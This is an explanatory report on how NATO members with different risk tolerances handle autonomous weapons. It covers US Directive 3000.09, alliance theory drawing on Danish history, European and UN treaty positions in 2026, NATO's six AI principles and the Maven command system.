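# How military alliances handle members with different risk tolerances for autonomous weapons

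## Why allies set different limits on the same weapons

Members of a military alliance plan operations together, base troops on each other's soil and share radar and intelligence data, but each government has its own view of how much risk a weapon justifies. In the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the longest dispute of this kind was over nuclear weapons. A newer one is over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own.

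Suppose two allies defend a stretch of border with one air-defence network. Radars from both countries feed it, and the interceptors belong to the larger ally. Several dozen attack drones approach a base. The larger ally has put its interceptors into a mode in which software chooses each drone and fires, while an officer watches and can call a halt. The smaller ally's government requires an officer to approve every target, but its radar is supplying the track that the next interceptor will follow. Cutting the feed would remove part of the base's defence, while leaving it running would help with a practice that the government forbids its own soldiers. The smaller ally can ask the larger one to wait for human approval, but some of the drones may then get through.

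### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. This definition closely follows the one in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, which governs such weapons in the United States. In the directive, selecting a target means identifying the particular object or group to strike. A weapon that an operator can stop is still autonomous if it can fire without anyone's approval, so the interceptors on the border qualify.

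Three senior Pentagon officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon does not require that review for supervised weapons that target equipment and defend a staffed base against sudden or massed attack, even if the weapons are connected to the base only by a network. An American unit could therefore field these weapons without senior review while an ally beside it prohibits the same use. The exemption may change. In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

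Remotely operated weapons differ from autonomous ones because a person who is not aboard actively controls the platform. A pilot who finds a truck on a screen and fires a missile at it has chosen the target and decided to attack.

AI that only recommends targets is harder to distinguish from an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon classes a weapon as semi-autonomous even if software finds, tracks and ranks targets and times the shot, as long as an operator decides which individual targets or which specific group to attack. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a difficult case. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones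 then hunt for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are carrying out the commander's selection or making their own.

CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. An alliance that accepted this would have to apply weapons rules to parts of its shared command network, and a smaller ally's radar feed would come much closer to being part of a weapon.

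A weapon's category depends on how it is used as well as how it is engineered. The American company Anduril makes Altius drones that can recognise and track targets and fly a whole mission by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as weapons that an operator supervises, but its chief executive told an interviewer in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Just Security concludes that a potentially autonomous weapon is reportedly in service as a semi-autonomous one. Another army could buy the same drone and let it attack without that approval. It can also be impossible to tell afterwards which way a weapon was operating. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to their operators. Some analysts called that fully autonomous use, which the manufacturer disputes.

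Allies set different limits on the same weapon because each has its own threshold, meaning its rule on what a human must decide before the weapon may fire. That threshold reflects the ally's view of human control, meaning what a person must know, decide or be able to stop when someone uses the weapon. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which American diplomats explained in 2016 was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the setting. The Pentagon is more open about its tolerance for risk. Its directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, which expressly does not mean never firing. A government can accept the whole American definition and still disagree about what level is acceptable.

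A reservation is a member's declared exception to an alliance policy or practice, whether or not it has legal form. A safeguard is a rule, procedure or device that lowers the chance of unauthorised, accidental or unwanted use of a weapon. A reservation need not change how a weapon works or who may fire it, though governments often present reservations as safeguards. Cohesion is the members' willingness and ability to keep common commitments and act together.

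### Being dragged in and being left alone

Political scientist Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984, online 2011) offers a possible explanation for why states that face the same adversary choose different thresholds. It traces much of allied behaviour to the fear of entrapment, or being dragged into an ally's war, and the fear of abandonment, or being left alone in one's own. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other, because a state that backs its ally firmly is less likely to be deserted but has less room to stay out of that ally's fights.

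A state's dealings with its adversary complicate its choice of how far to support an ally. Petersen (1987), in *Denmark and NATO 1949-1987*, describes how Snyder combined the two problems. A state that supports its ally and stands firm against the adversary reassures the ally and may deter attack, but it weakens its bargaining power over the ally and may set off a spiral of tension. A state that holds back support and conciliates the adversary restrains the ally and lowers tension, but it loses some of its reputation for loyalty and may embolden the adversary. Petersen calls the scheme an over-simplification, since governments plainly want all the benefits and none of the drawbacks.

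Allies that fear entrapment have reason to be cautious about autonomous weapons. A weapon that fires without approval could start or widen a clash before any minister knew of it, and the state hosting the launchers would be an obvious target for retaliation. Fear of abandonment can make a government more permissive. If it doubts that help will come in time, it has reason to want weapons that keep working with few soldiers and no radio link, and to avoid annoying the ally that makes them. Small states can also use permissiveness to gain standing. Petersen borrows the term "super-loyal" from the political scientist Robert Keohane for an ally that supports the alliance leader loudly and without question in the hope of gaining bargaining power. Keohane's "moderately independent" ally instead seeks influence by hinting that it might drift towards neutrality.

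The fear of being abandoned by allies and the fear of being drawn into their wars can lead a government to the same policy, as they did in Denmark in 1948 and 1949. After a war scare in the spring of 1948, Danish officials came to see their country as possibly the most vulnerable in western Europe. By Petersen's account, both fears led them to seek a defence union with Sweden and Norway. A Nordic pact would not draw Denmark into distant American conflicts. Danish politicians also remembered the German invasion of April 1940 and cared most about getting soldiers at once, which they thought Sweden might manage but the Western powers could not promise. They worried too that joining an Atlantic pact would provoke a Soviet attack before the pact had any defences. When the Nordic plan collapsed, they signed the North Atlantic Treaty, their third choice, after obtaining assurances that an attack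 on somewhere like Alaska would not oblige every member to declare war. A government's response to these fears depends a good deal on where it expects help to come from, and a state that trusts nearby troops more than distant technology may fear abandonment and still be wary of autonomous weapons.

### Geography, domestic politics and law

Geography affects how much an ally fears an attack or a mistaken launch. A state on the adversary's border has the strongest reason to want a weapon that reacts in seconds, but a mistaken launch would also do the most harm there. An ally an ocean away gets most of the deterrence and faces less immediate danger.

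Petersen calls domestic politics a third game, which every government plays alongside those with its allies and its adversary. In March 1949, Denmark's Social Democrats, Liberals and Conservatives passed the North Atlantic Treaty through parliament over the opposition of the Communists and the Radicals, a small neutralist party. The Radicals later had to accept NATO membership to govern in coalition with the Social Democrats, and by the early 1960s the parties that supported the official policy held 164 of the 175 seats. After 1979 this consensus came under severe strain, and Denmark began to record its disagreements in alliance communiqués. An ally's limits on autonomous weapons can likewise shift with an election or a change of coalition partner.

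Companies also set limits. In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had a dispute over issues including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

Some differences between allies are legal, and goodwill cannot remove them because a minister may not order what national law forbids. Allies already differ in this way over land mines and cluster munitions, which many of them have banned by treaty and the United States has not. No such treaty exists for autonomous weapons. States have discussed them for over a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a forum that decides by consensus. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), by the forum's expert group (GGE on LAWS), provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target with no human operator intervening in those tasks.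 A weapon still falls in this category if the target's parameters are set in advance. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told a United Nations meeting, but the review conference that November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States and Russia opposed one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Each ally's lawyers must therefore apply the general law of war to these weapons themselves, and they may reach different answers.

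### What one member can block

NATO cannot settle such a dispute by vote. By its own account, members of the North Atlantic Council, its main political body, and of every committee below it consult until they reach a decision that all can accept. The founding treaty does not require consensus. The rule grew out of practice, as the Swedish defence research agency FOI (2024) explains. After the 2003 quarrel over Iraq, some US senators proposed abolishing it, but it remained in place.

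Consensus in NATO requires less than unanimity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure*, a decision stands when no government states an objection, and nobody has to speak in favour. In 1999, every ally knew that Greece was uneasy about going to war over Kosovo, but Greece chose not to object and the alliance acted. For routine texts, officials often use the silence procedure, in which a draft passes unless someone objects before a deadline. Members cannot formally abstain, and the Secretary General cannot overrule them. A government with doubts can block the text, let it through, or negotiate the wording. If it wants to record its dissent without blocking the decision, it has to find another way to do so.

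Allies' power to block is strong, but it covers only positions and actions taken in NATO's name. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robotic weapons through the American forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its planners intend to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Their deadlines involve the armed services, Congress and the White House. A worried ally could refuse to endorse a NATO doctrine built on the command's methods, but it has no part in Washington's decision on whether the command exists.

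An ally's leverage comes from control over its own territory. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the Pentagon in June that an incident with a hastily fielded autonomous weapon could lead other countries to restrict or revoke American basing, access or overflight rights. He added that an adversary might set off such an incident on purpose.

NATO's nuclear arrangements had the same split between common policy and national ownership. American theatre nuclear warheads began arriving in Europe in September 1954. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 led the allies to press for a larger share in nuclear defence, and the American military chiefs proposed common stockpiles, with the United States keeping custody and control of the weapons (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). The United States never gave that up, and in May 2026 NATO still described American control and custody of the weapons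 in Europe as "absolute". Allies have contributed aircraft and bases, and all except France discuss policy in the Nuclear Planning Group, a NATO body dating from 1966. Some missiles also had dual-key arrangements, which required two governments to act before a launch. Guards can keep a warhead in a vault, but autonomy may be a setting in a weapon's software, which makes it much harder for an ally to know who holds it and whether it is switched on.

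### Six devices and how to judge them

Allies that could not agree but also could not separate have relied mainly on six methods. In the 1980s, Denmark added footnotes to NATO communiqués to mark the passages it did not endorse. Norway and Denmark limited what allies could station on their territory in peacetime. Rules on ship visits determined whether an ally's warships could enter port when their owner would neither confirm nor deny that they carried nuclear weapons. Sharing arrangements gave a second government some control over the weapon, or at least a say in planning. Governments have used national caveats to restrict what their own troops may do in a joint operation. Treaty and funding clauses have let states with different laws keep fighting together or let a legislature attach conditions to its money.

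An arrangement for handling dissent worked if it met two tests. The first is whether the dissent produced a safeguard that kept lowering the chance of unwanted use after the government that demanded it had left office. A dissenting ally earns no credit for a limit that the weapon's owner would have kept anyway, and the United States had its own reasons for keeping control of its warheads. The second is whether the dispute weakened the alliance's ability to act, for example by delaying a deployment or leaving a gap in a joint plan. Angry speeches count only if they had such an effect. The government that objected does not always bear the consequences. A state that refuses a risky weapon may lose influence or protection, or it may keep the protection while a neighbour hosts the weapon instead.

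## Where allied governments stand on autonomous weapons

NATO governments agree that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that people must answer for what the weapons do. They disagree about how much a person must decide before a weapon fires, and about whether a treaty should settle that question. Belgium has campaigned for a binding treaty, and the United States has worked to prevent one. Most other allies fall in between, and several use wording loose enough to cover different practices.

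### European formulas

Most European allies belong to the European Union, whose members have a joint position for the UN talks. They agree that humans must make decisions about lethal force, control the weapons they use and remain accountable for them. The EU wants to ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use within the law of war and regulate all others, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. Defence remains a national responsibility, though, and the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), a survey of European policies, found that the governments behind the joint position differ over how much autonomy they will accept.

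At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Belgium was the only NATO member among the seven states that led the push for a legally binding protocol, Jurist reported. The others were Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. A Belgian minister can already forbid Belgian soldiers to use a weapon, but the next minister can lift the ban. A protocol would bind later Belgian governments, as well as any ally that joined.

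Germany maintains that humans must make life-and-death decisions. It says how much control a weapon needs depends on the setting and the weapon's capabilities, and it counts both the control engineers design into a weapon and the control soldiers exercise when using it. Germany's export policy and military guidelines reject lethal systems that operate outside meaningful human oversight. According to the Lieber Institute, Germany regards human control as something the law of war already requires, so a future government could not simply treat it as a policy preference.

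France has promoted the two-tier approach alongside Germany since 2021, but its wording leaves commanders more room. It would prohibit "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems", meaning systems completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. It would allow "partially autonomous" systems under sufficient human control. French diplomats have explained that people can exercise that control when they develop and program a weapon and when they define the framework in which it will operate. The last human decision may therefore come before the weapon has found a target. France was the first EU member to publish a military AI strategy, in 2019, and that strategy prioritized rapid development over detailed rules.

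In September 2025, 39 of the CCW's 128 parties, including France and Germany, declared in Geneva that the draft text under discussion was a sufficient basis for negotiations and that they were ready to move forward. The declaration did not commit any of them to a particular threshold.

The United Kingdom did not join them. It told the UN Secretary-General that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. The promise is narrow because Britain defines such weapons as those that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", or outside human responsibility and accountability. A weapon that finds and attacks its own targets falls outside the definition if ministers judge that the human involvement suited the circumstances. Britain insists that this involvement amount to meaningful human control, but it prefers to judge each case separately and considers existing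 law adequate. The Lieber Institute links the similarity between the British and American formulas partly to how closely their forces work together.

The survey places the Netherlands near the British position, along with various Nordic, Baltic, and central and eastern European members of NATO. These governments emphasise operational context and existing law and are wary of a rigid definition of human control. The survey does not discuss them individually, so it is weak evidence about Norway, Poland or any single Baltic state. Poland, the Netherlands and the Baltic states also share the EU's joint position, while Norway is outside the EU. Several countries in these regions border Russia, which may make their governments reluctant to fix limits in advance, although this explanation does not come from the survey.

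Türkiye's position is closer to Washington's. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that Türkiye, Russia and India supported the American preference for something like guidelines rather than a binding treaty.

### What one formula permits and another forbids

The table applies the wording of four governments to four uses of a weapon. The results are inferences, and none of the governments has ruled on these exact cases.

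| Use of the weapon | Germany | France | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator approves each target | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed without senior review |
| Supervised interceptors shoot down drones attacking a staffed base | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed without senior review |
| A drone searches a set area for enemy radars and attacks any it finds | Doubtful | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed after senior review |
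| A lethal drone hunts with no limits on place or time and no responsible commander | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Allied governments differ most clearly over drones that hunt radars. The Israeli Harpy could detect and destroy radars by itself from the early 1990s, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. If a commander sends such a drone to patrol a 20-kilometre strip for two hours and attack any military radar that transmits there, the commander has chosen the area, the time and the type of target, but not the specific radar the drone destroys.

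British ministers could reasonably call those choices context-appropriate involvement, in which case Britain would not class the drone as fully autonomous. French officials could point out that a responsible commander defined the framework in which the drone operated. A German minister would have more difficulty justifying the mission. Germany requires a human to make the decision over life and death, and because radars have crews, a commander who chose only a strip of land and a type of target may not have made that decision. But Germany also lets the necessary level of control vary with context, so its lawyers might still approve the mission. If NATO planned it jointly, each government's legal advice could determine whether that country took part.

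Until September 2026, the UN draft included a rule that people must review every target selected by software before an attack. Such a rule would forbid the mission.

European governments may also struggle to apply their standards to equipment they do not fully control. France, Germany and Spain are developing a fighter that will fly with highly autonomous drones, and Britain, Italy and Japan have a similar programme. The Lieber Institute notes that even Europe's leading programmes rely heavily on American cloud infrastructure, sensor software and advanced computing components, and it questions how far European states can enforce their own standards. It cites no case of an American supplier overriding a European limit. The European Defence Fund makes human control a condition of its grants, but that condition does not cover software developed and paid for in the United States.

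### How Directive 3000.09 works

The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which sets out a procedure for approving weapons. When the Pentagon last revised the directive in 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The directive binds the American armed forces and defence agencies but not allies that buy American weapons, although American officials must approve those sales and could attach conditions.

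The directive covers armed systems that select targets or help to attack them. It excludes cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. A program that only proposes targets seems to be excluded because it is not a weapon system. Such programs already play a large part in American operations. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. The law of war applies to those strikes, but the directive's review of autonomous weapons probably does not.

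A semi-autonomous weapon needs no senior review if the military does not intend it to choose its own targets in any mode. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes counts as autonomous.

The exemption for the supervised defence of staffed bases also covers crewed vehicles. A second exemption covers supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, and a third covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming. All three apply only when the target is materiel (equipment), so an autonomous weapon that attacks people needs senior review, however closely an operator supervises it.

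In the first stage of the senior review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the weapon before formal development. The design must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment. The weapon must be able to complete an attack within the time and area they intended, or else break off the attack or ask an operator for more input. The officials also check that the design accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target, that realistic tests are planned, and that lawyers have made a preliminary assessment.

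Before the military fields the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research official, and the reviewers look for proof. Trained operators must have shown that they can exercise judgment with the actual equipment. The controls must show clearly what the system is doing and how to switch functions off. Tests must have included ways an enemy might try to confuse the weapon, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The weapon also needs a full legal review and a system for monitoring failures after fielding.

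Approval applies to a particular use. If developers substantially change an approved weapon's algorithms, targets, mission or operating environment, the new version has to go through both stages again. Commanders need approval before moving an exempt weapon into a use that requires review. An American officer in Europe could not, for example, turn a base's defensive interceptors into an autonomous attack weapon just by changing a setting. An allied government that hosts the interceptors benefits from this rule but has no part in enforcing it.

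In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive them. The directive does not define urgent need, set an expiry date for waivers, or require anyone to tell allies about them. A waiver removes the senior review, but the separate requirements for testing and compliance with the law of war still apply.

Pentagon officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* included one official's statement that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this. In the field, "in the loop" generally means that an operator approves each attack, but the directive allows approved weapons to attack without that step.

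American practice may be more cautious than the rules. Just Security interprets the directive as not currently authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. It knows of no reports that the military has deployed one, but notes that the Pentagon has never directly denied doing so. Allies cannot easily check because, according to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon discloses little about which weapons have gone through review.

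### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, orders an update to the directive and, CSIS notes, puts it on a fixed revision schedule for the first time. The directive used to change about once a decade, but allies may now have to compare their own rules with a new American version every year.

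The memorandum guides the update but does not prescribe its wording. Trump ordered national security agencies to speed up AI adoption by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The systems they adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A weapon that an officer can halt after it starts firing could meet that definition, but it would not satisfy an ally that requires approval before each shot.

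Trump also ordered officials to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The order does not rule out giving an allied government a way to stop a shared weapon, because an ally is neither a company nor an adversary. But it could make this harder if the mechanism depended on a European supplier.

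The memorandum mentions allies only once, in an instruction to share findings about threats from foreign AI. It does not require the Pentagon to consult them about the directive, even though American units would apply the new rules on allied territory and alongside allied soldiers. Senator Gallego's June letter warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire against allied forces and harm civilians in host nations. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex on sensitive matters, so allies may not know the full American policy.

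The 90-day deadline fell on 3 September. The Pentagon had not released a new directive by 26 September, according to the Washington Post report relayed by Yu, so allies could then read only the 2023 version.

In January 2026, Hegseth ordered AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models by the military. When Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls unprecedented coercive action against the company. The policy makes the law and the directive more important because it removes limits that suppliers might otherwise have imposed.

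### The Senate bill and the new command

On 10 June, five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" by law. The draft would partly define the phrase by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its mission, and take manual control if it failed. The system would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

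The bill would also write the directive's review process into law and ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced much of the language two days earlier, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text.

The committee did not object to autonomous weapons as such, and its draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. NOTUS pointed out that the draft still did not explain how much human judgment is enough. According to the Arms Control Association, the office that would have to test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June.

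For allies, the main advantage of a statute would be that it is harder to undo. A deputy secretary of defence approved the 2023 directive, and the Pentagon can replace it without a vote in Congress, but it could not repeal a law that way. After an accident in a joint operation, an ally could also request the records of how a weapon chose its targets, although the bill's reported terms do not give allies a right to see them.

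The same committee proposed a robotics and autonomous systems command responsible for training, doctrine and interoperability. Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters with some of the powers of an armed service. Congress must authorise a new unified combatant command, but the officials in charge of the project wrote in a memo of 30 November that the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act, according to Vincent. Their mission statement for the command describes building cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers, and mentions American forces and industry but not allies.

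The command could increase the number of American autonomous weapons in joint exercises and at European bases. It will not decide by itself how much human judgment a weapon needs, but the increase could affect allied arguments over that threshold. The allies' differences, which have mostly been over wording, would then come up in the daily planning of joint forces.

### The UN talks of 2026

Diplomats in Geneva had spent several years on a draft that set out what people must control when they use an autonomous weapon, and a majority of the states at the talks supported it in early September 2026. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Two other diplomats said that the United States had formally asked at least six countries to back its view, and one of the two took this as a sign that it was trying to reach a consensus.

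In the less favourable Washington Post account relayed by Yu, American and Russian diplomats heavily revised the draft during the last 15 hours of the talks, in a closed meeting without civil society observers. Both countries brought about ten legal experts each, nearly twice as many as other countries had, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The diplomats deleted a requirement to operate the weapons in a "predictable and reliable" manner, a provision on ethical considerations, and the rule that a person must review AI-selected military targets before an attack. The newspaper relied on anonymous sources, and neither government responded to its questions. Le Poidevin's report from the final day, based on separate diplomatic sources, also mentions late American and Russian changes and deletions.

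The Washington Post observed that the deleted provisions resembled the Pentagon's own rules. The first largely does, since the Pentagon's directive requires weapons to work as anticipated in realistic conditions and lists reliability among its principles for AI. The rule on reviewing targets differs from the directive, which allows a weapon to attack targets that no person has reviewed if the weapon has passed senior review or is exempt. The United States could not have accepted that rule for all autonomous weapons without changing its own policy, including on the interceptors that protect American bases. Some European allies would have faced the same problem with their own air defences.

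The CCW's review conference in November had to decide whether to open treaty negotiations. Belgium and its six partners wanted a mandate for a binding protocol, and a majority of governments argued that existing law was not written with automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a treaty. That figure may overstate their commitment because, according to Jurist, it includes states that were only "open to negotiating" one. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the law of war already covers the weapons.

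The conference decides by consensus, so it could not adopt the treaty mandate on 21 November over American and Russian opposition, despite majority support. It instead instructed the expert group to draw up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

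Under the new mandate, states will decide whether the instrument is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the group has finished drafting it. The group still has to settle how much human control to require, whether the rule on reviewing targets will return in some form, and whether to ban autonomous weapons that attack people, as Stop Killer Robots wants. Belgium and the United States can both take part without giving up their positions, which is probably why both could accept the compromise.

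The governments that prevented a treaty mandate in 2026 will also be able to block a protocol in 2028. If they allow one, it will bind only the states that choose to join. Belgium could then be legally required to limit a weapon that American forces remained free to use beside Belgian troops.

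## What NATO's common rules on AI and autonomy settle

The NATO governments that could not agree on a treaty in Geneva had already accepted a common text inside the alliance. In October 2021 allied defence ministers, including those of the United States, Belgium and Türkiye, endorsed NATO's first AI strategy, which was based on six Principles of Responsible Use. Allied leaders kept the same six principles when they revised the strategy in July 2024 to take account of generative AI.

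The principles apply to every kind of military AI, from translation software to missile guidance, which partly explains why they are so general. NATO calls them a baseline and says they do not override any ally's existing obligations. Allies with stricter rules can therefore keep them, and permissive allies give up little because the law of war already bound them.

### What the six principles require

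The table summarises what the allies promised under each principle and applies it to a battery of interceptors that shoots down attack drones. The last column is an inference from the wording.

| Principle | What the allies promised | What it means for the interceptor battery |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | To follow national and international law, including the law of war and human rights law where they apply | Each country's lawyers review the battery under their own law |
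| Responsibility and accountability | To use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and keep human responsibility clear | An identifiable officer answers for what the battery shoots down |
| Explainability and traceability | To make AI "appropriately understandable" and open to checks by NATO or national bodies | Investigators can find out from the logs why the software took an object for a drone |
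| Reliability | To define each use explicitly and test safety, security and robustness within it for the system's whole life | Engineers test the battery against the drones and weather they expect, and again after software updates |
| Governability | To allow appropriate human-machine interaction, detect and avoid unintended consequences, and be able to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system | The crew can see what the battery is doing and stop it |
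| Bias mitigation | To minimise unintended bias in development and data | Fairly little, because the targets are machines. It matters far more for software that identifies people |

Three of NATO's six principles depend on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", and the promise about judgment closely resembles the American wording. The United States could accept all of this without changing its own policy.

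None of NATO's six AI principles requires a person to approve a shot, but they do rule some things out. A drone that nobody can recall, and that does not disengage by itself when something goes wrong, would be hard to call governable. An army that tested a weapon only against drones and then aimed it at trucks would breach the reliability principle, because NATO ties testing to a defined use.

### Two governable batteries

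Suppose two allies buy the same interceptor battery. Its software detects an object, classifies it and aims, and a switch on the console sets how the battery fires. In "approve" mode, it fires only when an officer presses a button, while in "veto" mode it fires after eight seconds unless an officer stops it. One government orders its crews to stay in "approve" mode, and the other lets its crews use "veto" mode during a mass attack.

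Both governments can truthfully call the battery governable, since their crews have the same display, warnings and off switch. But if the software mistakes a rescue helicopter for a drone while the officer is busy with a broken radio, a battery set to "approve" lets the helicopter pass, while one set to "veto" shoots it down. Governability concerns whether the crew can stop the weapon, but a threshold also determines what the weapon does when the crew does nothing.

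The other principles do not separate the two governments either, because each can identify a responsible officer, keep logs and obtain legal approval. The reliability principle comes closest, because a government that allows "veto" would have to test the battery in that setting, including how often a tired crew catches a mistake within eight seconds. If the allies agreed on a minimum score, it would in effect limit the use of "veto", but NATO's published summaries contain no such score.

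### The autonomy plan and the review board

NATO addressed autonomous systems separately in October 2022, when defence ministers endorsed an Autonomy Implementation Plan. In its summary of the plan, NATO applies the six principles to autonomous systems that use AI. For lethal autonomous weapons, it adopts the guiding principles that the CCW's members endorsed in 2019, which affirm that the law of war applies fully and that the CCW is an appropriate forum for discussing these weapons. NATO also promised to work alongside any guidelines the CCW later agreed. The allies in effect left the question of human control to the CCW, where the United States and Russia have since blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

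The plan also aims for allies to have "a shared understanding and characterisation" of autonomous systems and to "effectively manage different levels of autonomy" when they deploy such systems together. The second aim suggests that NATO expects these differences to last.

The same ministers created the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to turn the principles into checks. Each ally nominates one member, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The board guides the people in charge of AI projects in NATO's own bodies, who periodically assess their own compliance with the principles. It is also supposed to produce a certification standard that NATO's bodies must follow once it exists. NATO describes this as a process standard, so it would probably cover how a team builds and checks a system, not when a weapon may fire.

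National armed forces can use the board's tools if they wish. The board's listed functions do not include inspecting an ally's weapons or stopping a project, and NATO instructed it not to raise "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

The board started work on the standard on 7 February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year, according to Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). The policy timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026), updated on 9 November, records the start of the work but not its completion. The board may have finished a version for internal use. *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research* (Gustave, 2026), a set of slides from NATO's military headquarters, lists a "Certification Standards Framework" as part of NATO's AI policy but does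 not describe it.

The 2024 revision added goals that could give the principles more force. The allies want a growing range of standards and assessment templates, an alliance-wide network of AI test centres, and commitments on AI in NATO's planning of members' forces. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that NATO released only an official summary with few details at the time. Some testing has begun, and a NATO range in Latvia ran its first evaluation campaign for uncrewed systems in March 2026.

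### Maven, the system NATO runs itself

Members own nearly all the weapons NATO would use in a war. The alliance's own main AI system, Maven Smart System NATO, is software for commanders. It is a version of a product that the American company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025), a NATO training headquarters in Norway, called Maven Smart System NATO the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system.

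Maven puts data from many sources into a common structure, so that different countries' records of the same kind of aircraft or unit match. Staff can then use language models and other software to search the data, plan operations and work on targets. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), from the alliance's communications and information agency (NCIA), lists targeting among Maven's uses. NCIA completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, only six months after NATO set out what it needed. *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan, 2025) reports that the allies agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition.

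Maven reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026 and has more than 10,000 users. NATO's security board has cleared it for the alliance's classified network. The Joint Warfare Centre's announcement, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), describes these technical and security approvals but does not mention an assessment against the six principles. The 2021 strategy committed NATO to "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before deploying AI, and officials may have carried one out without announcing it.

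Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs the Maven task force, said in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that NATO controls the software, owns the data, keeps it on its own servers and decides on every update. A Palantir executive said in October that neither the company nor the US government could switch Maven off, according to Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. As the supplier, Palantir has an obvious interest in giving that assurance.

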